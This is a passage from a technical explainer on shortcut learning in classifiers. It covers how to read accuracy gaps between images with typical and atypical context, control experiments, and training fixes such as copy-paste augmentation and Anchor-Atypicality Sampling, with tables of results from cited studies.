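A cue that is right with probability *p* shifts the log-odds by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so context has the same weight in the first and second rows. If the object looks like a toaster, a kitchen raises the probability of "toaster" from 95 to 99.4 percent, and a bathroom lowers it to 67.9 percent. The classifier answers "toaster" in both settings, so its accuracy is the same.

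A large gap can therefore come from optimal use of context, and a gap of zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores context. Real collections also mix clear and blurry pictures. If half are clear and half are blurry, and the observer can tell which is which, it scores 97.5 percent on matched pictures and 47.5 percent on mismatched ones, a gap of 50 points. The gap we should expect from an optimal classifier depends on how hard the targets are to see.

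### More reliance than the data justify

One response is to compare the classifier with an ideal observer instead of with zero. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance here is measured by how much more closely a model's answers follow the shortcut cue than the intended one. In the example above, the observer who always follows context has a bias of zero.

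They made a similar comparison with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99 percent reliable as a cue, varied the background's reliability, and trained a ResNet-18 on each mixture. As the background became more reliable, the network's accuracy rose sharply on matched images and fell on mismatched ones. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less, so the network relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified.

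Hermann and colleagues attribute the excess reliance to *availability*, how easily a network can extract a cue. In simple images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network favoured the larger shape, sometimes even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing the colour from the background made the network rely on the bird more often. Availability may also explain why a classifier would rely too much on a kitchen that fills the frame around a small toaster.

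The excess can even appear when context adds nothing. In a sharp photograph, the toaster alone settles the label, so an ideal observer has no use for the microwave. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied an artificial version of this case:

1. Each example has one feature that always equals the label (+1 or −1), a shortcut that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and 298 features of pure noise.
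2. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as those of the perfect feature.
3. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, then tested it on others in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time.

The model classified every training example correctly, but it classified fewer than 40 percent of the test examples correctly. It was right on about 90 percent of the test examples whose shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30 percent of the rest.

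This happens because many sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly, and standard training tends towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. The shortcut's values are so large that a weight of 0.1 on it has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The model therefore relies heavily on the shortcut and uses the noise to memorize the exceptions, which doesn't help with new examples. Puli and colleagues report the same kind of dependence in neural networks.

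A gap may reflect optimal use of context, and this explanation is most plausible when the target is blurry, tiny or half-hidden. If people can easily name the target from a tight crop, an ideal classifier would probably show almost no gap. With ordinary photographs, we rarely know how reliable each cue is, so we usually can't calculate the exact gap an ideal classifier would show.

### Reliance that leaves no gap

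A classifier can depend on context and show no gap if the context is too weak to change its answer. This can also happen in at least three other ways.

Erasing one object at a time can miss a shortcut when the cues are redundant. Suppose a classifier answers "toaster" whenever it detects a microwave or a kettle, and every matched photograph contains both. Erasing either object alone gives a gap of zero, but erasing both gives a gap of 100 points. Other measures can fail in a similar way. In a Waterbirds experiment with two shortcuts, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a score for how available a feature is to a network missed the shortcut that the network learned later.

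If all the toasters are large and sharp, a classifier may score 99 percent on both splits and still depend on the microwave when a toaster is hard to see. Testing with smaller or partly covered toasters would show this. The classifier's probabilities might also show it, since they can fall on the mismatched split while its answers stay the same.

Splits sorted by whether an image contains a microwave don't test whether a classifier depends on wall tiles. A classifier that depends on tiles will show no gap if they are equally common in both splits.

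### Cues that are available but unused

A cue can predict the label without the classifier using it. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-9 images with the target removed. These networks classified about 40 to 50 percent of test images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing among the nine classes, so the backgrounds contained a good deal of information about the label. But these networks had only backgrounds to learn from, and their accuracy doesn't show what a network trained on whole images uses.

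A network trained on whole pictures can also be tested on backgrounds alone. This comes closer to measuring whether it relies on the background, but it can still mislead. EfficientNet, trained on all of ImageNet, named the right class for only 11.9 percent of the backgrounds, which is about chance. Yet its accuracy on pasted targets fell by 11.9 points when their backgrounds were random instead of matching. ResNet-50 did better on backgrounds alone, at 17.8 percent, but fell by only 6.0 points. EfficientNet's answers evidently depended on the background when a target was present, even though the background alone wasn't enough for a correct answer.

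Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four networks on whole photographs from each of eight agricultural datasets. They then tested the networks on patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each photograph, enlarged to the usual input size. Most of the plant was out of view in these patches. Average accuracy on the patches exceeded chance for six of the eight datasets. The table shows three of those six and one of the other two.

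| Dataset | Chance | Whole photographs | Patches | Patches with equally common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 | Two of four networks at chance |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 | Above chance for all four |
| PlantDoc | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 | Not tested |

The DeepWeeds result looks less dramatic once the classes are balanced, because the networks probably gave the most common label to almost every patch. The same explanation fits two of the WeedCrop networks. On balanced patches, they had an accuracy of about 50 percent and an average F1 of about 33 percent, the scores a two-class network gets by labeling every patch the same.

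OpenSprayer is better evidence, because all four networks remained above chance after balancing. They were trained on whole photographs, so they must have learned features also present in the patches. But some patches may include part of a plant, particularly those from the centre. And a network that uses soil colour when nothing else is available may not use it when a weed is in full view.

### Training a second model without the correlation

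The strongest control is to train two models, one on data in which the cue accompanies the target and one on data in which it doesn't, and test both on both splits. If the mismatched images are simply harder, both models should do worse on them. The part of the gap that comes from learning the correlation is then roughly

gap of the model trained with the correlation − gap of the model trained without it.

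Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used this design for sounds. They paired each of five target sounds with a companion that often occurs with it in real recordings, such as laughter with applause. Each target had two training sets, one with the companion in every clip of the target and one with it in none. In both sets, the clips of the other four classes did not contain the companion. The score is the average of recall for the target and recall for everything else, and the gap is the score with the companion minus the score without it. The last column is the difference between the two gaps.

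| Target and companion | Gap, trained without companion | Gap, trained with companion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | −9.8 | 7.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog, clock | −3.5 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| Bird, wind | 8.3 | 17.6 | 9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 0.6 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.0 | 26.8 | 26.8 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the model trained with the companion does significantly better on clips that contain it than on clips that don't. Four pairs meet this criterion. Bolaños and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of the companion, but the two test sets contain different clips of the target, which may not be equally difficult.

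For birds, almost half the gap also appears in the control model, which never had wind to learn from, so the windy clips may just have clearer birdsong. For applause, the control model does worse on clips with laughter, so the 7.5-point gap probably understates how much the other model relies on laughter. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 to 8 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the differences in the last column have margins of about 11 to 13 points, and only those for applause and liquid are clearly above zero.

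Dogs and clocks are the only pair with no evidence of a shortcut. A ticking clock identified the target perfectly in training, since no other class had one, but removing it made no significant difference. Perhaps the network picks up barking more easily than ticking. A strong correlation in the training data doesn't establish that a classifier uses it.

The experiment leaves out clips with the companion but no target, so it doesn't measure how often laughter alone triggers the answer "applause".

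Xiao and colleagues trained one network on ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures and another on composites with random backgrounds. The second network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds. On composites with random backgrounds, it scored 17.3 points higher than the first. Part of this advantage may come from training on composites. Training the first network on composites whose backgrounds came from images of the same class as the object would have removed this source of advantage.

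The control requires training a model, so researchers can't use it on a classifier that a company offers only as a finished product. It also removes only the correlation the researchers chose. Of 30 applause clips Bolaños and colleagues inspected, 21 had labels for crowd sounds, so even a model trained without laughter could have learned to rely on crowd sounds.

### When is context legitimate evidence?

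Even if the classifier clearly uses the microwave, people can disagree about whether it should. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling frequent combinations of objects and backgrounds "spurious correlations", because context often helps. For example, many species of fungi grow only in certain surroundings. Their network trained on whole photographs of fungi scored 47.6 percent, and the one trained on crops scored 45.0 percent.

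They also compared whole images with crops around the target on several general test sets. SigLIP2, like CLIP, matches images with text.

| Test images | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a classifier) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 60.9 | 64.6 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied places and positions) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 60.7 | 59.4 |

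Janouskova and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off, in which removing the context lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises it where context misleads. The SigLIP2 results on ImageNet fit this interpretation, though some crops may have missed the target. The ObjectNet gain for ConvNeXt is weaker evidence because much of it could come from enlarging the object. Cropping to the centre of the picture alone raised the score from 25.7 to 37.5.

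The usual reply is that the answer depends on the images the classifier will be used on. In the example with toasters and hair dryers, suppose following context gives the right label for a share *q* of those images. Following appearance gives the right label 80 percent of the time. Context is therefore the better guide only if *q* is above 80 percent, but the gap is 100 points whatever the value of *q*.

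The same reasoning applies to choosing between real classifiers. Suppose A scores 97 percent on matched images and 70 on mismatched ones, and B scores 90 and 88. They do equally well when

97*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 90*q* + 88(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 0.72. A is the better choice if more than 72 percent of the images will be matched, even though its gap is 27 points and B's is only 2.

This reply seems right about average accuracy, but average accuracy may not be what matters. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring buildings usually share the same level of damage, so looking at the neighbours helps on average but hurts when a building's damage differs from theirs. A rescue team may care most about the one collapsed building in an intact street. The share *q* may also be unknown, or it can change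 after the classifier goes into use.

Some researchers would call a cue spurious even if it stayed reliable. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious cue as one with no meaningful connection to the process that produced the data. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, which has no clinical relevance to the patient's age. By their definition, the tag would still be spurious if it always predicted age correctly. They add that judging whether a connection is meaningful takes expertise in the subject.

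These positions reflect different definitions of a shortcut. The field has no unified formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). The table applies three criteria to the observer who follows context and to the linear model that Puli and colleagues trained.

| Criterion for a shortcut | Observer who follows context | Linear model with a perfect feature |
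|---|---|---|
| The rule fails where the intended rule would still work | Yes | Yes |
| The cue adds information in training but none in use | Only if the association disappears in use | No, it adds none in training |
| The model relies on the cue more than is optimal in training | No | Yes |

The first criterion is the definition by Geirhos and colleagues used so far, with "go by appearance" as the intended rule. The second, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), is based on whether the cue adds any information about the label once the intended feature is known. Taken literally, this criterion does not count the linear model as relying on a shortcut, although that model fails badly when the correlation reverses. The third follows Hermann and colleagues. A researcher who reports a shortcut should state the intended rule and the conditions in which the classifier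 will be used, because the same gap can count as a shortcut under one criterion and as appropriate use of the cue under another.

### What saliency maps and edits add

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. If the maps highlight a microwave in many photographs labelled "toaster", the microwave is a possible cue to test. But Tomaszewska and Biecek argue that such maps show which regions influence a classifier, not how it relates the things in those regions. For example, two pictures of the same two triangles in different arrangements can belong to different classes, yet the maps can highlight both triangles in each picture.

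Adebayo and colleagues tested how well these maps reveal shortcuts by training some models to depend on an artificial cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) and others not to. The maps could reveal a tag or stripes if the researcher already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for blur. The maps also sometimes suggested dependence in models that had none. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods they tried helped participants who hadn't been told about the possible cues.

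Bolaños and colleagues had more success by collecting explanations over many clips. They kept the moments that most influenced each model, had six audio-language models describe them, and looked for recurring descriptions. This exposed three of the four shortcuts that met their criterion. For birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to investigate further.

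Editing images can then test a suspected cue directly. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed which of their models depended on a cue by adding it to images that lacked it and counting how often the answer changed to the associated class. They classed a model as dependent if the answer changed this way more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class. To test whether a classifier relies on microwaves to identify toasters, we would add a microwave to pictures without a toaster and count how many answers change to "toaster".

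An edit can also become a cue itself. Karjauv examined a photograph of a garden spider on its web. ResNet-50 labelled the area around the spider "spider web", but switched to "garden spider" there when a patch covered the animal. When Karjauv instead removed the spider by inpainting, the model correctly labelled the area "spider web", but adding the same patch to this spider-free picture brought back "garden spider". In this one photograph, at least, the web alone can't explain the "garden spider" label, even though the first switch looks like dependence on the web.

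## What does it mean when a larger model or a training fix narrows the gap?

Developers who find a gap usually want to shrink it by switching to a larger model or changing how they train the one they have. A smaller gap is an improvement only if it comes from a higher score on the mismatched split. It can also come from a lower score on the matched one.

### Gaps across families of models

Gairola and colleagues measured the gap for several model families on their typical and atypical COCO splits, which they had sorted by NPMI. They did not try to reduce the gap at this stage.

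| Model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 network | AP for drawing boxes | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO with a Swin-L network | AP for drawing boxes | 5.4 |
| The same, trained three times as long | AP for drawing boxes | 5.6 |
| The same, trained on Objects365 first | AP for drawing boxes | 5.7 |
| Grounding DINO | AP for drawing boxes | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | F1 for naming objects | 8.6 |
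| CLIP | mAP for naming objects | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | mAP for naming objects | 11.0 |

Every model in the table has a gap, so the problem persisted after the classifiers of 2018 and 2020. Gaps in different scores aren't comparable, so the last column can't be read as a ranking. A detector's AP falls when the detector finds the toaster but draws the box badly. The F1 used here pools all objects in all images, so common categories such as people affect it most, whereas mAP counts all categories equally.

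The choice of score can affect the gap more than the choice of model. When Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 with a method described below, the gap was 3.9 points in F1. In separate runs with the same method, it was 9.2 points in mAP. The runs may have differed in length, but most of the difference probably comes from the score. We therefore can't tell whether CLIP, with a gap of 9.5 in mAP, depends more on context than the DINOv3 probe, with a gap of 8.6 in F1.

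Comparisons within a model family are safer. Co-DINO has a much smaller gap with a Swin-L backbone than with ResNet-50, although the two differ in design as well as size. The differences among the three Swin-L versions are too small to interpret on splits of 465 and 389 photographs.

### Does scale help?

OpenCLIP was trained on about five times as many image-caption pairs as CLIP, yet its gap is 1.5 points larger. One comparison is weak evidence that more data doesn't help, especially since the two datasets also came from different sources. In an appendix, Gairola and colleagues report more comparisons on STRANGE-Bench, their set of generated scenes. The gaps below are averages over scenes with zero to four partners.

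| Models compared | What increased | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenCLIP | Data, from 400 million to 2 billion pairs | 10.8, 14.7 |
| DINOv1, DINOv2, DINOv3 | Data, from ImageNet to 142 million and 1.7 billion images | 19.3, 21.5, 23.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | Size of the model | 16.5 to 11.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S to ViT-H+ | Size of the model | 28.1 to 19.8 |

The gap grew with all three increases in data, but each increase also changed where the images came from, and DINO's training method changed between versions. Testing the effect of the amount of data alone would require training the same model in the same way on a tenth of a collection and then on all of it. These comparisons give no reason to expect more data to close the gap, but they don't establish that more data widens it.

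In theory, more data alone might not help. NPMI depends on proportions, so a collection ten times as large with the same mix of photographs has the same NPMI for toasters and microwaves. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* that CLIP's training strengthens the link between an object and a context when the two appear together more often than chance predicts. On their account, this link persists unless the collection samples objects and contexts uniformly. But a larger collection contains more examples of each rare combination, and a model with enough capacity might learn from them.

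Larger models had smaller gaps, but not all of the improvement for OpenCLIP comes from size. The number at the end of a model's name is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, but their gaps are 16.5 and 14.7 points, so 1.8 of the 5.5 points of improvement came with smaller patches. Going from ViT-L/14 to the larger ViT-H/14 reduced the gap by only 0.4 points.

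DINOv3 improved with size more than the change in its gap suggests. From the smallest version to the largest, the gap fell by 8.3 points, while F1 on scenes built around never-seen combinations rose from 19.0 to 52.8. The largest version presumably also did much better on typical scenes, which kept the gap wide.

### Both scores can move

The change in a gap is

change in gap = change in matched score − change in mismatched score.

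A fix that adds 10 points to both the matched and mismatched scores doesn't change the gap, while a fix that only lowers the matched score by 10 points shrinks the gap by 10. Gairola and colleagues trained Co-DINO with several kinds of augmentation (automatic changes to the training images), and the results show why both scores must be reported along with the gap.

| Training of Co-DINO | All COCO | Typical | Atypical | Gap |
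|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 43.5 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 8.7 |
| Standard (resizing, cropping, flipping) | 51.8 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Mosaic | 45.8 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| Copy-paste | 52.1 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 |
| Copy-paste with Anchor-Atypicality Sampling | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |

Mosaic, which stitches four training photographs into one, has the smallest gap in the table, but it lowered the typical score by 7.1 points and the atypical score by 4.3. Anyone who chose it for its gap would get a worse detector. The detector trained without augmentation also has a smaller gap than the standard one, although it scores lower on both kinds of photograph.

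Mosaic narrows the gap partly because it lowers both scores. If both had dropped by the same proportion, the gap would have shrunk from 9.2 to about 8.0. It shrank to 6.4, so the detector also lost a smaller share of its score on atypical photographs, 14 percent instead of 17. That may be a real reduction in dependence, but it came with a large drop in scores.

Singh and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2020 when they compared ways of training a ResNet-50 on their 20 biased pairs, though the numbers are only of historical interest.

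| Training | Exclusive mAP | Co-occur mAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| Dropping the co-occurring images | 28.4 | 28.7 | 0.3 |
| Ten times the weight on exclusive images | 30.4 | 60.8 | 30.4 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 37.2 |

Dropping every training image in which the target appears with its usual context almost eliminated the gap, but it did so by lowering the co-occur score by 37.5 points, because it discarded nearly all the examples for most targets. Feature splitting, proposed by Singh and colleagues, improved the exclusive score slightly more and lowered the co-occur score by only 0.2 points. The gap alone makes feature splitting look much worse than dropping the images, even though it scored higher on both splits.

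Feature splitting works as follows:

1. It divides the features that feed the classifier's last layer at random into two halves.
2. When a training image shows skis without a person, it replaces the second half with a recent average, so the classifier has to learn skis from the first half.
3. It gives such images extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of co-occurring to exclusive images. For skis, which have only 29 exclusive training images, the weight is about 8.7.
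4. For all other training images, and for every test image, it uses both halves.

The gains on the exclusive images average 4.3 points but are very uneven. Skis gained 24.2 points and skateboards 19.5, together about half of the total gain over the 20 targets. The test set has only 9 exclusive images of skis, so a few photographs could change the average noticeably. UnRel, the collection of unusual scenes, provides better evidence: feature splitting raised mAP there from 42.0 to 52.1 without further training. This test covers only three targets, but it uses photographs that Singh and colleagues didn't select with their own bias score.

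### Pasting in unlikely companions

Copy-paste augmentation cuts objects out of some training photographs and pastes them into others. XPaste, a version of it, also pastes objects from an image generator. Both can put a giraffe beside a toaster, but only by accident. Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), which Gairola and colleagues propose, does it on purpose. It takes the category of the largest object in the photograph as the anchor *a* and pastes an object of category *j* with a probability proportional to

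exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(*a*, *j*)) / 2),

where pairs that never appear together count as having an NPMI of −1. With the NPMI of 0.5 from the earlier example, a toaster photograph would be about 14 times as likely to receive a giraffe as a microwave.

The complete method has two more parts. In the last stage of training, the model also sees 7,805 generated scenes of unlikely combinations. Gairola and colleagues then average the resulting weights with those of the model trained without this stage. Here are the results for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier, in F1:

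| Training of DINOv3 | COCO typical | COCO atypical | COCO gap | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Copy-paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| XPaste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| XPaste with AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Compared with standard training, XPaste with AAS raised both COCO scores and raised the atypical score more, which is a desirable way to narrow the gap. Copy-paste has a slightly smaller COCO gap, but only because its typical score fell.

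Most of the improvement comes from the pasting itself. XPaste alone reduced the COCO gap to 4.1 points and the synthetic gap to −0.7. When Gairola and colleagues trained each version four times, the average COCO gap was 4.2 points for XPaste and 4.1 with AAS, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. AAS more clearly improved average F1 on never-seen combinations, from 95.1 to 96.1.

Gairola and colleagues tested the sampling rule without the generated scenes or the averaging in the linear-probe version of DINOv3. The rule alone reduced the synthetic gap from 8.1 to 6.0 and left the COCO gap at 5.9. These are single runs, but they suggest that the rule has a modest effect on generated scenes and little or none on real photographs, at least when the pretrained network stays fixed.

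### Does the synthetic result carry over?

The generated training scenes for AAS came from the same pipeline as the test scenes, so the classifier may have learned what objects look like when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws them, in tidy wide shots with every object fully visible. The fall in the gap from 22.2 to −0.8 therefore may not mean that the classifier has lost its strong dependence on co-occurring objects.

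The copy-paste version pasted only real cutouts and used no generated images during fine-tuning, yet its synthetic gap fell from 22.2 to 4.3. Familiarity with generated images therefore can't explain most of the reduction. It could explain part of the further drop to −0.8 with XPaste, which also includes generated objects.

Gairola and colleagues ran three checks of their own:

- **Unseen categories.** The generated training scenes used only 40 of the 80 categories. On the 3,234 test scenes made up entirely of the other 40, DINOv3 with AAS had a gap of −1.1. The classifier hadn't simply memorized the objects in those training scenes, but the style of the pictures was the same.
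- **Another source of co-occurrence counts.** Using NPMI from Objects365 to choose the training pairs changed the results by at most 0.3 points. This is a weak test, because 542 of about 600 pairs were the same under both sources.
- **Another generator.** On the three-partner scenes redrawn with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gap for Co-DINO was 2.8 points with XPaste and 1.8 with AAS, so AAS kept its advantage. On the original generator's versions, the gaps had been −0.7 and −1.8.

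The last check is the most relevant to this question, but it supports a narrower claim than the main result. It shows that the advantage of AAS over XPaste doesn't depend on one generator, but the absence of any gap may still depend on the generator used. The two generators are also closely related, and the check covered the two detectors but not DINOv3, which has the most striking result.

Real photographs from another collection are a harder test. On Objects365 images, sorted by that collection's own NPMI, DINOv3 had a gap of 7.9 points with standard training and 7.7 with XPaste and AAS. Scores on both splits were almost unchanged. A classifier with no measurable gap on the generated scenes can therefore still have nearly its full gap on photographs. Confounds such as target size could account for some of the 7.7-point gap, but they can't explain why the scores didn't improve.

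Fine-tuning Grounding DINO on COCO with pasted objects, with or without AAS, raised its overall COCO score by 1.6 to 2.0 points but lowered its scores on the Objects365 splits by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

### When one cue replaces another

A fix can also reduce a model's reliance on one contextual cue but increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues found this in their 2023 Whac-A-Mole paper, when they used UrbanCars to test methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

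The make-up of UrbanCars helps to explain how this happens. The background and the object each match the car in 95 percent of the training images. Suppose we give extra weight to the images with a mismatched background, until each background is equally common with each type of car. The background then contains no information about the car, but because the two cues are independent, the object still matches the car in 95 percent of the reweighted images. A classifier that can no longer rely on the alley is likely to rely more on the fire hydrant. If we measured only the background gap, we would report a success and miss the greater reliance on the object.

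Mosaic may have introduced a new dependence in DINOv3. It reduced the average gap on the generated scenes to 6.7 points, from 22.2 with standard training. But with Mosaic, F1 was 57.8 when the target stood alone in natural surroundings and 84.2 when it had four typical partners, compared with 91.3 and 88.6 for standard training. Every Mosaic training image combined four photographs, so the classifier may have learned to expect many objects and to name too many when there is only one.

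AAS varies the companions but pastes them onto ordinary backgrounds, so it could have made models rely more on surroundings. DINOv3 showed no sign of this, scoring 94.9 on lone targets in natural surroundings and 97.3 in unusual ones.

### Generated photographs and corrections without retraining

Skis without a person are rare in COCO, so Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, generate more of them. Their method, DecoupleGen, starts from a real photograph of skis with a person:

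1. It fine-tunes an image generator on that photograph, so that a new word comes to stand for everything except the skis and the person.
2. It asks the generator for skis in that background, either alone or with a different companion.
3. A program that labels the regions of an image checks the result. DecoupleGen keeps the image only if it contains skis and no person.

Erasing the person by inpainting can leave the skis floating. Redrawing the scene lets the generator put them on the ground, while the background stays close to the original.

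Liang and colleagues added 96,000 such images to COCO-Stuff, trained a ResNet-50, and reported a 5.4 percent improvement over the standard classifier on COCO. They use Singh and colleagues' exclusive and co-occur splits, and also compute mAP for the 60 other object categories and for all 171 categories. A method that improved results on rare images by worsening them on the rest would do badly on at least one of these measures.

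They also tested DecoupleGen on NICO, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. Accuracy on the worst combination of object and context rose from 35.0 to 49.2 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 85.3 to 85.8 percent. Adding the same number of images generated from ordinary text prompts left the worst combination at 33.5 percent, so adding generated images isn't enough by itself. An earlier method, which uses feedback from a classifier to guide the generator, also reached 49.2 percent, so DecoupleGen's advantage over it is at most half a point of overall accuracy.

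Peng and colleagues correct CLIP without retraining it. They estimate which patches of an image belong to the background, calculate the score that the background would produce alone, and subtract it:

adjusted score = score of the image − score of its background alone.

Suppose CLIP scores a photo of a toaster in a bathroom 0.45 for "toaster" and 0.50 for "hair dryer", and the bathroom alone would score 0.02 and 0.30. Subtracting the bathroom's scores leaves 0.43 and 0.20, so the answer changes to "toaster". The method also combines the object's features with those of other backgrounds and includes the result in the prediction. The reported accuracy is higher both on average and on the worst group.

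This correction probably works better for backgrounds than for co-occurring objects, because it treats a patch as background if the patch resembles none of the possible labels. If "microwave" is one of the labels, patches that show a microwave will hardly count as background, so subtracting the background will leave most of their influence in place.

### What to report

Anyone who claims to have reduced a dependence on context should report the matched and mismatched scores, the score on the complete ordinary test set, and both scores on a second pair of splits built differently. The second pair should share as little as possible with the training fix. If the fix uses generated images, real photographs from another collection are a good choice. Differences as small as those between XPaste and AAS also require repeated training runs.

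The F1 results for DINOv3 from Gairola and colleagues show how much this changes the picture:

| Training | All COCO | COCO typical | COCO atypical | Objects365 typical | Objects365 atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 40.1 | 32.2 |
| Mosaic | 69.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 26.8 | 22.0 |
| Copy-paste | 81.6 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| XPaste with AAS | 82.5 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 40.0 | 32.3 |

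Mosaic has the smallest gap on Objects365, at 4.8 points, but the lowest score in every column. XPaste with AAS is the best choice for pictures like those in COCO, whether or not the co-occurring objects are typical. On Objects365, plain copy-paste scores higher than XPaste with AAS on both splits, although their gaps are almost the same, at 7.5 and 7.7 points.
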